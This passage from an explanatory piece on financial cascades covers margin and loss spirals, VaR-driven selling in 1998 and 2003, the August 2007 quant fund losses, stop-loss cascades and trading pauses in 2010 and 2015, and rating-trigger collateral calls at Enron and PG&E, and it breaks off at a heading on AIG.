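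Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe two spirals that follow from this. In a loss spiral, falling prices reduce traders' equity, so they sell and prices fall further. In a margin spiral, the selling makes the market more volatile and harder to trade in, so lenders raise margins and traders must sell even if they have suffered no new losses. In the earlier example, the 9 corresponds to the loss spiral and the 18 to the margin spiral. The two usually occur together.

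### LTCM and the yen in 1998

Long-Term Capital Management, or LTCM, was a hedge fund that bet on price gaps closing. It bought older US government bonds, which were slightly cheap because few people traded them, and sold short the newest ones, which were slightly expensive. It made a similar bet on Italian government bonds against German ones before the euro launched. The gaps were small, so LTCM had to borrow heavily for the bets to pay well.

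According to Danielsson and Shin, the fund's success attracted imitators, including the trading desks of the big investment banks. Their buying narrowed the gaps and cut everyone's profits. Calm markets also encouraged them to borrow more, which narrowed the gaps further. On 6 July 1998, Salomon Brothers disbanded its bond arbitrage desk. As traders unwound such positions, the gaps widened and everyone with similar bets lost money. Lenders demanded more margin from the most indebted of them, who had to sell too.

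Danielsson and Shin's account of LTCM closely matches the models, including the deceptive calm and the sudden reversal. But the trigger in their account is the margin call, and VaR limits play no part. LTCM is therefore good evidence that leverage and forced sales can reinforce each other, but only indirect evidence about VaR.

Something similar happened in the currency market that October. Hedge funds, banks and some companies had borrowed yen at low interest rates to buy dollar assets. On 7 and 8 October the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112, then recovered to 119 by the New York close. Over the week it lost roughly 15% against the yen but less than 2% against the German mark. Bad news about the US economy should have hurt the dollar against both currencies, so the difference suggests that traders were rushing to repay their yen loans. The difference can't show how many of them sold dollars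 because of a formal limit and how many sold out of fear.

### The Japanese bond sell-off of 2003

The best-documented case of VaR selling is the fall in Japanese government bonds in the summer of 2003, which people in that market call the "VaR shock". Officials still use it as one of two reference episodes when they budget for interest costs, according to a 2023 magazine article from Japan's Ministry of Finance.

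In June the yield on ten-year bonds was below 0.5%. An auction of 20-year bonds went badly on 17 June, banks took profits and hedge funds sold. As bond prices fell, the ten-year yield rose, reaching 0.69% by 19 June. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2003) reports that the higher volatility then pushed investors who relied on VaR models over their limits, and that their selling made the price moves worse.

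The ten-year yield reached 1.6% in September, and the standard deviation of its daily changes, measured over 60 days, rose from 0.02 percentage points to more than 0.07, according to an analysis quoted in Macrosynergy's *Quantitative easing and "VaR shocks"*. Under the VaR formula, a bank that measured volatility this way would have had to cut its bond holdings by over 70%, before counting any losses. The losses were also heavy, since a rise in yield from 0.5% to 1.6% lowers the price of a ten-year bond by about 10%.

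Japan's banks were unusually exposed to such a loop. GlobalCapital's *The Impact Of Risk Management On The Recent Market Volatility* reported that market participants believed most of these banks used VaR as their main measure of risk. Many had bought the same bonds, so they would have hit their limits at about the same time.

Still, VaR selling was probably not the main reason yields rose so far. *Price Developments of Japanese Government Bonds in 2003*, a Bank of Japan study by Nakayama, Baba and Kurihara, concludes that the swings basically reflected changes in the outlook for Japan's economy, and that other factors mattered during certain periods. Dollar yields also climbed, by as much as 1.4 percentage points, which was more than Japanese yields did. The BIS attributes the worldwide sell-off partly to better growth prospects and partly to changing expectations of US Federal Reserve policy.

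The timing also limits how much VaR can explain. Nakayama and colleagues date the sharp rises in yields to two separate periods, from late June to early July and from late August to early September. A loop of forced sales can explain the speed of the first rise, but it doesn't easily explain why yields rose sharply again almost two months later, unless fresh news restarted the loop. Most likely, news about growth set the direction, and VaR limits made the moves faster and larger than the news alone would have.

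### When limits don't force sales

VaR limits can cause a cascade only if firms are close to them. Mizrach looked for signs of this at Bear Stearns, the investment bank that collapsed in March 2008, and at Goldman Sachs, which survived. Neither bank's VaR showed any trend until the crisis was well under way. Goldman's VaR was slightly higher than Bear's, and Bear's leverage was falling. Mizrach thinks that the VaR limit didn't constrain Bear until it began to shed assets in the summer of 2007, and that the level of VaR was little help in predicting trouble.

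Mizrach points to other differences between Bear Stearns and Goldman Sachs. Between February 2005 and May 2007, the share of Bear's assets held in special-purpose entities, separate legal vehicles that made its accounts harder to read, grew from about 3.5% to 11.3%, while Goldman's share never exceeded 2%. The share of Bear's assets without a reliable market price nearly doubled in the year before it failed. Mizrach also asks why the fall was so steep when it started in subprime mortgages, which were a small part of the financial system.

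This is a serious challenge to any account of 2008 that rests mainly on VaR, but the data are limited. Mizrach's VaR figures come from one quarterly filing a year and cover each bank as a whole. Different desks' positions partly offset one another, so a bank can be well under its overall limit while one of its desks is at its own limit and selling. The theory also predicts steady VaR for a bank that keeps adjusting its positions to stay at a limit, so steady figures don't show whether the limits affected trading.

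Firms can also decline to sell. GlobalCapital notes that a breach forces a sale only where the firm's policy is rigid. Managers can otherwise raise the limit or allow time to return to it. Some portfolio insurers ignored their formulas in 1987 when prices looked too low. British regulators also relaxed a rule after the attacks of 11 September 2001, suspending for several weeks a test that required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25% fall in the market. Danielsson and Shin mention this as a sign that the regulators understood the danger of forced sales. Such discretion lowers the loop gain, but a limit that managers waive whenever it would force a sale may not protect the firm.

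Finally, investors without VaR limits may want to buy. According to the analysis that Macrosynergy quotes, selling in Japan led to more selling until yields were high enough to attract such investors. In Institutional Investor's *Mass in motion*, a manager at the bond investor Pimco says that large funds with long horizons can profit from such moments, but that they have to know whether the market is in a temporary panic or values have changed for good. Investors faced the same problem in October 1987, when few could tell sales triggered by a formula from sales prompted by bad news. Until buyers can tell the difference, they will wait for a lower price, and firms with limits may have to keep selling until the price falls that far.

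## What happened to quantitative funds in August 2007?

In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful American hedge funds reported record losses, although the S&P 500 rose on four days out of five. Nearly all of them chose their stocks with computer models, so the episode became known as the "quant meltdown". Unlike the forced sales of 1987 and 2003, it did not pull down a whole market. The funds were probably linked because they held many of the same stocks. Through such overlap, a fund can lose money because of another fund that it has never traded with or lent to.

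### How a trade becomes crowded

A long/short equity fund buys stocks it expects to do well and sells short stocks it expects to do badly. To sell short, it borrows shares, sells them and buys them back later. If the two sides are equal in value, the fund is "market-neutral", meaning that when the whole market rises, it gains about as much on one side as it loses on the other. Its profit comes from the difference in returns between the two sides. That difference is usually small, so the fund borrows to magnify it.

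With $25 million of capital, such a fund might hold $100 million of stocks long and $100 million short, a leverage of 8:1. If the long stocks fall by 1% and the short ones rise by 1%, the fund loses $2 million, or 8% of its capital. To get back to 8:1, it has to close $16 million of positions, eight times its loss. The firm at its VaR limit also had to trade a multiple of its loss. The fund sells stocks it owns, which lowers their prices, and buys back stocks it has shorted, which raises theirs. Both price changes cause losses for any other fund with the same positions.

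Quantitative managers often hold the same positions because they find the same patterns in the same historical data. For example, cheap stocks have tended to beat expensive ones, and stocks that have risen for six months have tended to keep rising. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) adds that many managers controlled their risk with the same few commercial software packages, which probably made their portfolios more alike.

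As more money followed these patterns, profits shrank. One simple strategy that Khandani and Lo simulated earned an average of 1.38% a day before trading costs in 1995 and 0.13% in 2007. Investors still expected the old returns, and a manager who refused to borrow more would have fallen behind competitors. Khandani and Lo calculated that a manager would have needed almost 9:1 leverage in 2007 to match what the strategy earned at 2:1 in 1998.

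Crowding also raises the loop gain. Suppose that funds with identical positions hold $50 billion long and $50 billion short at 8:1 leverage, and that closing $1 billion on each side moves prices against them by 0.1%. A 1% move against both sides makes them close $4 billion on each side, which moves prices by another 0.4%. The gain is 0.4, and the 1% shock grows to 1.7%. If new funds double the total positions, the gain is 0.8 and the same shock grows to 5%.

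### Five days in August

Khandani and Lo couldn't see the funds' holdings, so they simulated a strategy that should lose money when someone sells a large portfolio quickly. Each day it buys the stocks that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better, with the largest positions in the stocks that moved most. It makes money when yesterday's price moves reverse, as they often do. If a big seller is still selling the same stocks, yesterday's losers fall again and the strategy loses money.

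They ran it on about 3,600 US stocks, and also scaled the results up to 8:1 leverage:

| August 2007 | Strategy at 2:1 leverage | Strategy at 8:1 leverage | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.0% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |
| Week (daily returns added) | −0.43% | −1.72% | +1.57% |

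The main indexes of stocks, bonds, currencies and commodities showed no unusual moves on Tuesday and Wednesday, when the losses began. By Thursday evening, the simulated strategy with 8:1 leverage had lost about 27% of its capital in three days. Real funds had similar losses. According to newspaper reports that Khandani and Lo quote, a Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by Wednesday, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week.

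The S&P 500 barely reflected these losses because a market-neutral fund that closes its positions buys about as much as it sells. If its long stocks fall by 3.4% and its short stocks rise by 3.4%, an index that holds both groups in equal amounts doesn't move. The fund loses 3.4% on each side, which at 8:1 leverage is 27% of its capital. The index fell sharply on Thursday, however. Khandani and Lo suspect that ordinary share funds were by then cutting their risk too, but worries about the US mortgage market could explain that fall just as well.

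Most of the losses reversed on Friday, but only funds that still had their positions got the full benefit. A fund that ran the 8:1 strategy all week without changing the size of its positions would have lost less than 2%. But its leverage would have climbed to nearly 11:1 by Thursday evening, which its lenders might not have tolerated. If it had cut its positions that evening, it would have missed some or all of Friday's rebound, losing about 14% over the week if it halved them and 25% if it closed them all.

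### Did the prices really come back?

As with the 1987 crash, the recovery helps to show how much of the loss came from forced selling. The Dow regained only about a quarter of its loss by the end of 1987, but quantitative strategies recovered almost fully within a few weeks, according to *The August of Our Discontent* (2017) by AQR, an investment firm whose own funds were among those affected.

Friday's gain in the simulation is weaker evidence than it seems because the strategy builds a new portfolio every day, so the positions that made money on Friday were not the ones that had lost money on Tuesday. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008), a follow-up with the same main title as the original study, avoids this problem by using portfolios that stayed fixed for a month.

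In the follow-up, Khandani and Lo ranked 1,500 US stocks on five measures that quantitative funds commonly use. Three compare a company's book value (its assets minus its debts), earnings or cash flow with its share price to identify cheap stocks. The other two measure share-price momentum and earnings momentum. For each measure, they bought the highest-ranked tenth of the stocks and shorted the lowest-ranked tenth.

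The three portfolios of cheap stocks drifted down from the start of July, while the two momentum portfolios rose until 8 August. At 8:1 leverage, the book-value portfolio would have lost 24% between the morning of 1 August and the close on 7 August, and the price-momentum portfolio would have lost about 31% on 8 and 9 August. By the close on Monday 13 August, all five were within 2% of their values on the morning of 8 August. Their holdings hadn't changed, so the prices of the same stocks had recovered.

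Cheap stocks can drift down for many reasons, so Khandani and Lo also looked at trading volume. If funds were closing positions based on these measures, stocks near the top and bottom of the rankings should have traded unusually heavily. The five rankings never explained more than 5% of the differences in turnover between stocks before July, but they explained over 10% in early August. This is good evidence that portfolios of this type accounted for much of the trading. But every trade has a buyer and a seller, so turnover alone can't show whether the funds were closing these positions or others were opening them.

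### Dating the sales to the minute

To find out when the selling started, Khandani and Lo simulated a market maker. Every five minutes it bought the 10% of stocks that had just fallen most, shorted the 10% that had just risen most, and closed the positions five minutes later. In the first three days of August it earned an average of between 0.04% and 0.07% per round. It lost about 0.01% per round on 6 and 7 August, 0.19% on 8 August and 0.10% on 9 August, and didn't make money again until 14 August.

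Khandani and Lo found two bursts of selling by running this simulation on separate groups of stocks and tracking the five portfolios through the day. The first was on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. The second lasted from the market's opening on Monday 6 August until about 1:00 p.m. The journal version, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2010), gives the same times.

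This is consistent with the daily strategy having made money that Monday. The strategy was then betting that Friday's price moves would reverse, and it only began buying Monday's losers for Tuesday. Selling that started on Monday morning would therefore have caused a loss on Tuesday, which is when the strategy did lose money.

The exact dates are still somewhat uncertain, because Khandani and Lo identified them partly by eye, from charts. They also infer what the sellers owned from which portfolios lost value. On both 1 and 6 August, the sellers seem to have held stocks that were cheap relative to book value and shorted stocks with strong earnings momentum. On the other three measures, Khandani and Lo infer opposite positions for the two days. Either different portfolios were being sold on each day or the method is too coarse to identify the portfolio.

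### When the buyers stepped back

Khandani and Lo think the worst losses came when market makers withdrew on 8 August. The official market makers on the New York Stock Exchange had to keep trading, but by 2007 hedge funds were doing much of the same work and could stop at any time. After losing money on Monday and Tuesday, some of these funds may have stopped to protect themselves too, because they expected more selling than they could absorb. With fewer buyers, each forced sale moved prices further, which raised the loop gain.

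Losses were far larger on 8 and 9 August than earlier in the week, but the rankings explained about the same share of turnover. That would fit a shortage of buyers better than a surge of selling. But trading in stocks with extreme price momentum jumped on 8 August, when the momentum portfolios began to lose heavily, so heavier selling could account for part of the losses.

Khandani and Lo's measure of how far a trade moves the price is also evidence of a shortage of buyers, but its timing fits that explanation poorly. The measure rose well before the crisis, and its next sudden increase came on Friday 10 August, when prices were already recovering. To illustrate the earlier rise, they estimate that a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved the price as much as a $353,000 trade had on 2 July. That seventyfold difference is largely a result of their formula, in which a trade's effect grows with the logarithm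 of its size. The same estimate implies that a trade of a given size moved the price only one and a half times as far on 26 July as on 2 July.

Investors who kept buying did well. Positions that the daily strategy opened in response to price moves on 8 August earned 8.2% in five days, without extra borrowing.

### Who sold first?

Khandani and Lo infer from prices, trading volume and simulations that somebody sold one or more large market-neutral portfolios quickly. They think the most likely seller was a fund or bank trading desk with several businesses, which had lost money on mortgages and sold shares because they were the easiest assets to turn into cash. It may have faced a margin call or decided to reduce its risk. The timing fits this explanation, since firms usually finish valuing their portfolios a few days after the end of a month, and July had been a bad month for credit.

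The results by company size also fit this explanation. Khandani and Lo split the stocks into ten groups by size and found that, over the three bad days, their daily strategy lost most in some of the middle groups, where they expect quantitative funds to be most active. The strategy made money on all three days in the group of smallest companies, whose shares are hard to trade in bulk.

"What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?" also compares the episode with August 1998, when LTCM was in trouble and the same strategy seemed to escape unharmed. The paper treats the difference as a sign that markets had since become more closely connected. But its figures show that the strategy lost 1.6% on 31 August 1998 and gained 6.6% the next day, so the contrast is less complete than the paper suggests.

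Khandani and Lo acknowledge that the selling could have started without a forced seller. Several managers may have seen the trouble in credit markets and separately decided to borrow less, without realising how many others held the same stocks. The first sales would then have been closer to common-mode triggering, and the cascade would have begun when those sales pushed other funds to cut their positions. Prices would look much the same whether or not the first sales were forced.

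The evidence also doesn't show which rules made the other funds sell. Khandani and Lo mention stop-losses, lenders' limits and voluntary caution as possible causes, but they didn't observe any fund's positions or risk limits. Value-at-risk limits could have produced the same pattern, but their findings don't establish that August 2007 was a value-at-risk cascade.

Some people thought the models had simply stopped working. Cliff Asness of AQR rejected this explanation a month later in *The August of Our Discontent* (2007). Time reported that his first argument was the size of the moves. AQR had an obvious interest in rejecting the explanation, and large losses alone don't prove forced selling, because markets produce extreme moves more often than most models assume. The recovery in prices is a stronger argument, because funds using models that had stopped working would have been unlikely to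 make back their losses within days.

In 2007 Khandani and Lo wrote that some of the professionals involved already knew what had happened. A year later they withdrew the claim. They now thought that even the people who had made the trades might not have been fully aware of what was going on around them.

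## Do stop-loss orders and automatic trading pauses deepen a fall?

Khandani and Lo could not see which rules made quantitative funds sell in August 2007. Stop-loss orders are easier to study because each has a trigger price set in advance, and the bank or exchange holding the order keeps a record of it. Once triggered, a stop-loss order becomes a market order, which guarantees a sale as long as anyone is bidding but does not guarantee the price.

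### How one stop sets off the next

An exchange keeps its waiting orders in an order book. Suppose a share last traded at $20.00, and buyers are bidding for 300 shares at $19.90, 400 at $19.70, 500 at $19.40, 600 at $19.00 and 1,000 at $18.00. Three investors have stops below the current price. Someone then sells 400 shares with an ordinary market order:

| Seller | Stop price | Shares | Sold at |
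|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary seller | none | 400 | 300 at $19.90, 100 at $19.70 |
| First stop | $19.75 | 600 | 300 at $19.70, 300 at $19.40 |
| Second stop | $19.50 | 800 | 200 at $19.40, 600 at $19.00 |
| Third stop | $19.25 | 700 | 700 at $18.00 |

The stop-loss orders turn a 1.5% fall in the price into a 10% fall, although nobody has learned anything new about the company. The third investor wanted to sell at about $19.25 but receives 6.5% less.

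The sequence can happen only when buy orders are scarce. If buyers had wanted another 300 shares at $19.70, the whole first stop order would have sold at that price and the second would not have triggered. The sales must also happen quickly, and a computer can complete all four before a new buyer has seen the first.

Investors can add a limit, a price below which they will not sell. If the second investor had set one at $19.30, the order would have sold 200 shares at $19.40 and left the other 600 on offer at $19.30. The fall would have ended there without triggering the third stop. But the second investor would still own 600 shares and would lose more if the price kept falling for good reason.

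### Round numbers in the currency market

In *Stop-Loss Orders and Price Cascades in Currency Markets* (2002), Carol Osler looked for such sequences in exchange rates. She had obtained the Royal Bank of Scotland's order book for August 1999 to April 2000, which held 9,655 orders, worth over $55 billion in total, to trade dollars against yen, pounds or euros. Osler's *Currency Orders and Exchange Rate Dynamics* (2003) describes these as the first available data on individual orders of this kind.

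Stop-loss orders made up 43% of the total. The rest were take-profit orders, which resist a price move because they buy when a currency falls to a chosen level and sell when it rises to one. Stop-loss orders do the reverse, which adds to the move.

Take-profit and stop-loss orders both cluster around round numbers such as 123.00 yen to the dollar. Take-profit orders tend to sit exactly on the round number, stop-loss orders to sell just below it, and stop-loss orders to buy just above it. Of the stop-loss buy orders that the bank carried out, 14.3% had trigger rates in the ten steps just above a rate ending in 00, compared with 6.9% in the ten steps just below. A falling currency would therefore trigger take-profit buying at the round number and then, if it fell further, a batch of automatic stop-loss selling.

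Osler tested whether prices behave as this pattern implies, using minute-by-minute quotes from January 1996 to April 1998. In the 15 minutes after crossing a round number, the dollar moved an average of 0.061% further against the German mark, compared with 0.054% after crossing an arbitrary number. The gap is tiny, about one unit in the last decimal place that dealers quoted, but round numbers had the larger average in 51 of 58 ten-day periods. The dollar also turned back more often at round numbers (59.3% of the time) than at arbitrary ones (54.8%), as expected from the take-profit orders.

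A single batch of stop-loss orders could make the price move faster after it passes a round number. To test whether stops also trigger further stops, Osler compared them with take-profit orders. A take-profit order pushes the price back towards where it came from, so it can't trigger a chain of others. If stops don't trigger chains either, the two kinds of order should have similar effects.

Stop-loss orders had a larger and longer-lasting effect than take-profit orders. The tendency of exchange rates to turn back at round numbers faded within half an hour, while their faster movement after crossing those numbers was detectable for at least two hours. Bigger batches of stops don't seem to explain the difference. When a rate rises to a level ending in 00, Osler estimates that take-profit orders outweigh stops there by an amount equal to 9.3% of all executed take-profit orders. Just beyond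 that level, stops outweigh take-profits by only 2.3%. The smaller imbalance had the larger effect, which is good evidence that stops trigger other stops in chains.

The averages probably reflect a few large moves and many ordinary ones. Rates crossed round numbers roughly five times a day, and traders told Osler that noticeable cascades happened at most once a week, or about one crossing in 25. If cascades were that frequent and the other crossings had no extra effect, each cascade would have to add about 0.18% to produce the average gap for the mark. That is three times the normal move after a crossing, but much smaller than a crash.

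Larger cascades are possible because some stop-loss orders are very large. The largest in the data was for almost $450 million, more than twice the largest take-profit order. Among orders of at least $50 million, 62% of the stop-loss money sat close to rates ending in 00, compared with 28% of the take-profit money. Other traders can't see these orders and may mistake the selling for a sign of bad news, as in Gennotte and Leland's account of portfolio insurance. Osler quotes a Deutsche Bank report on 7 March 2002, when the dollar dropped more than 3% against the yen. The bank described one wave of stop-loss selling as the dollar fell below 130.50 yen and another at 130. The dollar then fell below 129.80 and reached 129.40 within seconds.

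Osler's price data end more than a year before the order data begin, so the test assumes that customers had the same habits in both periods. The test also can't prove that the stops caused the moves. Osler considered whether central bank trading could explain the pattern, but banks would have had to resist each move at the round number and then join it just beyond. Leaving out the months with reports or official talk of Japanese intervention barely changed the results for the yen. It is harder to rule out that traders who follow price charts sell by hand when a currency falls through a round number. Their selling would look much like stop-loss selling in the quotes, and would amplify the fall in much the same way. Osler doesn't claim that stops are the main cause of large currency moves, and thinks many such moves have nothing to do with them.

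### US shares on 24 August 2015

Stop orders drew much more blame after the US stock market opened on Monday 24 August 2015. In the first 15 minutes, more than 20% of the companies in the S&P 500 and 40% of those in the Nasdaq 100 traded over 10% below their previous close, according to SEC figures in the CFA Institute's *Did Investor Stop Orders or Liquidity Disincentives Cause Aug 15 Flash Crash* (2016).

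Some of the worst trouble was in exchange-traded funds, which hold a portfolio of assets and trade like a single share. Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. That morning many shares opened late or stopped trading, so arbitrageurs had trouble valuing the funds that held them and hedging what they bought. Fund prices could then fall well below the value of the holdings and trigger stop orders, which depend only on the fund's price.

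Suppose a fund's price was $50 on Friday and its holdings are now worth $46. Buyers are scarce, so the fund trades at $42.50, which triggers an investor's stop-loss order set 15% below Friday's price. The next bid is $35, so an order meant to limit losses sells $46 of assets for $35. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* describes a similar case, in which a financial adviser's 15% stops led to losses of about 30%.

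Trading halts were supposed to interrupt such falls. Under the limit up-limit down rule, US exchanges halt a security when its price moves too far too quickly. There were 1,278 such halts that day, and 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products (mostly funds), an average of more than three each. 80% of all exchange-traded products had none. According to the CFA Institute, many securities hit their limits again soon after trading resumed. A halt gives buyers time to arrive, but the waiting sell orders are still there when it ends. A halt in a share can also disrupt trading in the funds that hold it, because traders need the share's price to value those funds.

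It is uncertain how much of this was due to stops. Stacey Cunningham of the New York Stock Exchange said that market orders rose sixfold in the first half-hour while market makers withdrew, according to Markets Media's *Industry Seeks to Short Stop Orders*. Some of those orders must have begun as stops, but the SEC staff's research note, *Equity Market Volatility*, doesn't break them down by origin. Dave Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*, says the 88-page note is factual, with little or no conjecture.

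BlackRock's *US Equity Market Structure* (2015) says excessive use of market and stop-loss orders made matters worse. BlackRock sells exchange-traded funds, so it had reason to blame investors' orders rather than the funds. But the paper also lists late openings, halts and traders' fear that exchanges would cancel their trades as contributing factors. It reports that US-listed funds holding bonds or foreign shares generally traded normally. Investors can place stops on those funds too, which suggests that stops did most of their damage where buyers already had trouble valuing or hedging a fund. Late openings can't be the whole explanation either, because a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 swung violently even though every Nasdaq-listed share opened on time, according to InvestmentNews.

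In response, the New York Stock Exchange stopped accepting stop-loss orders, as described in *Strengthening U.S. equity*. A broker can still watch the price and send a market order when it reaches the customer's level. To address the repeated halts, its sister exchange NYSE Arca widened the range of prices at which a security may reopen, and extended a halt automatically if buy and sell orders were badly out of balance. If the range is too narrow, a security can reopen at a price that leaves many sell orders unfilled, and those orders then push it straight into another halt.

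### When trading firms' own systems paused

During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, some buyers withdrew because of their own safeguards. US share indexes were already down more than 4% that afternoon when they fell another 5% to 6% in minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the staffs of the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), describes the episode as two shortages of buyers.

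The first was in E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and then began selling them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. By 2:45:28 the amount of outstanding buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of its morning level. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems then automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover.

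The second shortage was in individual shares and exchange-traded funds. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy them had programmed their systems to stop trading if prices moved beyond set thresholds. The fall in the futures and in a large index fund set off these pauses at many firms at about the same time. Before resuming, staff at each firm had to consider whether the prices might be bad data, whether the firm was near its risk limits, and whether its computers could cope with the volume. Several feared there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet.

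Some firms resumed trading with wider spreads or smaller orders, and a significant number left the market altogether. Others traded by hand but could follow only some of their usual securities, because volume had risen almost tenfold. Dealers who usually filled retail customers' orders themselves sent most of those orders to the exchanges, where bids were already scarce.

Retail stop-loss orders then triggered sales when there were very few buyers. In some shares the only bids left were "stub quotes" of as little as a penny, placeholders that market makers posted to meet their duty to quote a price at all times. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. The futures were recovering by then, so bad news about the whole market can't easily explain why these securities kept falling. But over 98% of the shares traded in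 those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their 2:40 price, and most securities were back to normal by about 3:00.

These pauses did harm by removing buyers, like the market makers who withdrew in August 2007, so that everyone else's sales moved the price further, whereas stops add to the amount for sale when the price falls. In the earlier example with a gain of 0.6, each $1 billion of sales lowered prices by 0.2%. If enough buyers paused to double that to 0.4%, the gain would rise to 1.2 even with no additional sellers.

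The first pauses look like common-mode triggering, since the systems were reacting to the same plunge in index prices and would probably have paused regardless of what competitors did. Later withdrawals could have been part of a cascade, as missing bids made prices stranger and gave the remaining firms more reason to leave. The regulators' account is based on interviews with the firms, and it doesn't separate the effect of the automatic pauses from the effect of the human decisions that followed. Without the pauses, frightened traders might have switched off many of the same systems by hand a little later.

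### Why firms still want the pauses

A firm whose system keeps buying on false prices can lose a great deal in seconds. On 6 May even trades at real prices were risky, because that evening the exchanges and FINRA cancelled all trades at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 levels. Suppose a firm had bought a share for $15 that was worth $40 at 2:40, then resold it for $30 as the price recovered. It would expect to make $15, but the exchange cancels the purchase and lets the sale stand. The firm now owes a share that costs $40 to replace, so it loses $10. Firms that expect this have good reason to stay away when buyers are most needed. BlackRock's mention of cancelled trades in 2015 suggests that fear of cancellation was still keeping buyers away five years later.

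FIA (2024), a trade association for the futures industry, maintains that risk controls on automated trading have proven effective in volatile markets when firms and exchanges used them. This claim covers both exchanges' and firms' pauses, which had very different effects on 6 May. The five-second pause in Chicago stopped buyers and sellers of the E-Mini together, whereas a firm's private pause removed only that firm's orders while other people's stop-loss orders kept triggering sales. Prices recovered after the Chicago pause, but this is only one case, and they might have recovered anyway. The repeated halts of August 2015 show that stopping both sides helps only if enough buyers come back.

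## What happens when a downgrade or a price fall triggers demands for collateral?

A stop-loss order reacts to a price, but many loans and trading contracts contain rating triggers, which react to a borrower's credit rating. This is the grade an agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's (S&P) gives a borrower for its likelihood of repaying. If the agency lowers the rating, the trigger lets the lender make an immediate demand, often for collateral (a collateral call). The firm then has to find cash when it has just become less creditworthy, so enough of these demands can cause the default that the lenders feared.

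S&P's grades run from AAA down through AA, A and BBB, with plus and minus signs for the smaller steps, or notches. Moody's equivalents are Aaa, Aa, A and Baa, with numbers for the notches. Ratings of BBB− or Baa3 and higher are "investment grade", and lower ratings are "junk".

### What the clauses demand

After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Moody's (2002) asked nearly 1,900 US companies to list their rating triggers. It analysed the replies of 771 companies with investment-grade ratings or ratings just one notch lower, and 675 of them had at least one trigger. Together they reported 2,819 triggers with 3,681 possible effects, including these:

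| Effect of a downgrade | Number | Share of all effects |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower must post collateral or a similar guarantee | 794 | 21.6% |
| Borrower pays a higher interest rate or price | 776 | 21.1% |
| Contract ends, usually a swap, and the borrower pays what it owes on it | 313 | 8.5% |
| Borrower is in default | 194 | 5.3% |
| Bank loan falls due early | 148 | 4.0% |
| Bondholders can make the borrower buy back its bonds | 110 | 3.0% |

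These are counts of clauses, so a minor lease counts as much as a billion-dollar credit line. One contract can also have several effects, as with some swaps that first became more expensive for the borrower, then required collateral after a further downgrade, and finally ended.

The harshest clauses often took effect when a company lost its investment-grade rating, so different lenders could make their demands on the same day. Currency traders' stop-loss orders similarly execute together when the exchange rate moves just past a round number.

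Some rating triggers could lead to another downgrade even if they didn't require the company to pay anything. If Motorola's rating fell below a set level, the banks behind its $1 billion credit line gained first claim on its US inventory and unpaid customer bills. Once triggered, such a clause leaves less for the other lenders if the company fails, and Moody's warned that it might then have to lower its rating of those lenders' debt by a notch or more.

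### Why lenders want triggers that can hurt them

A lender that charges a low interest rate because a borrower is safe wants better terms if the borrower becomes risky. It also doesn't want to be the only one without collateral when other lenders have it. But terms that protect one lender can leave the borrower unable to pay the others.

Suppose a firm has 5 in cash. Its contracts require it to post 2 in collateral after one downgrade and another 6 after the next. The first downgrade leaves it with 3. The firm couldn't post the 6 that another downgrade would require, which is a reason for the rating agency to downgrade it again. If the agency does so, the firm defaults, even if its business hasn't changed since the first downgrade.

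The lenders might prefer to avoid this, but no single lender can. Suppose three lenders are each owed 2 of the 6. If one gives up its claim, the firm still owes 4 and has only 3, so it defaults and that lender has no collateral. Two lenders would have to give up their claims together to prevent the default, but each would rather be the one that receives collateral.

The Californian utility PG&E failed in a similar way. According to CFO, a downgrade allowed banks to stop funding its commercial paper, a form of short-term debt. Not repaying that debt put PG&E in default on several kinds of longer-term notes and bonds. The state's power exchange also demanded collateral for all of PG&E's electricity trades, and the company filed for bankruptcy. Pamela Stumpp of Moody's called the result of such triggers "mutual assured destruction" for borrower and creditor.

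### Enron's last two weeks

Enron was already in serious trouble before a downgrade triggered a demand for collateral. On 8 November 2001 it disclosed that it would have to correct more than four years of accounts, removing about $500 million of reported earnings. It was downgraded within days, and on 19 November it warned that, because of the downgrade, it had one week left to repay a $690 million debt or post collateral against it. If it did neither, its partner in the deal could sell the partnership's assets. The Los Angeles Times' *Enron May Be Forced to Settle $690-Million Debt* reports that these included a Brazilian gas company that Enron had hoped to sell for $250 million in cash. Enron had already used up its $3 billion credit line.

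A further downgrade could make another $3.9 billion fall due. Enron acknowledged in a filing that it couldn't survive this, according to Fox News' *Enron Hits Decade Low After Debt Warning*. S&P was considering whether to lower Enron's rating from BBB−, the last notch above junk.

Enron lost its investment-grade rating on 28 November. *Enron downgraded to junk bond status; bankruptcy a risk* (De Rouffignac, 2001) put the debts this triggered at $3.3 billion, somewhat less than the filing had. The downgrade also hurt Enron's energy-trading business. A planned merger with Dynegy, a rival, collapsed the same day, and Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

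The triggers clearly left Enron less time to find money, and without them it might have lasted longer. But they do little to explain why it needed rescuing, since its reported profits had been false for years.

### AIG in September 2008

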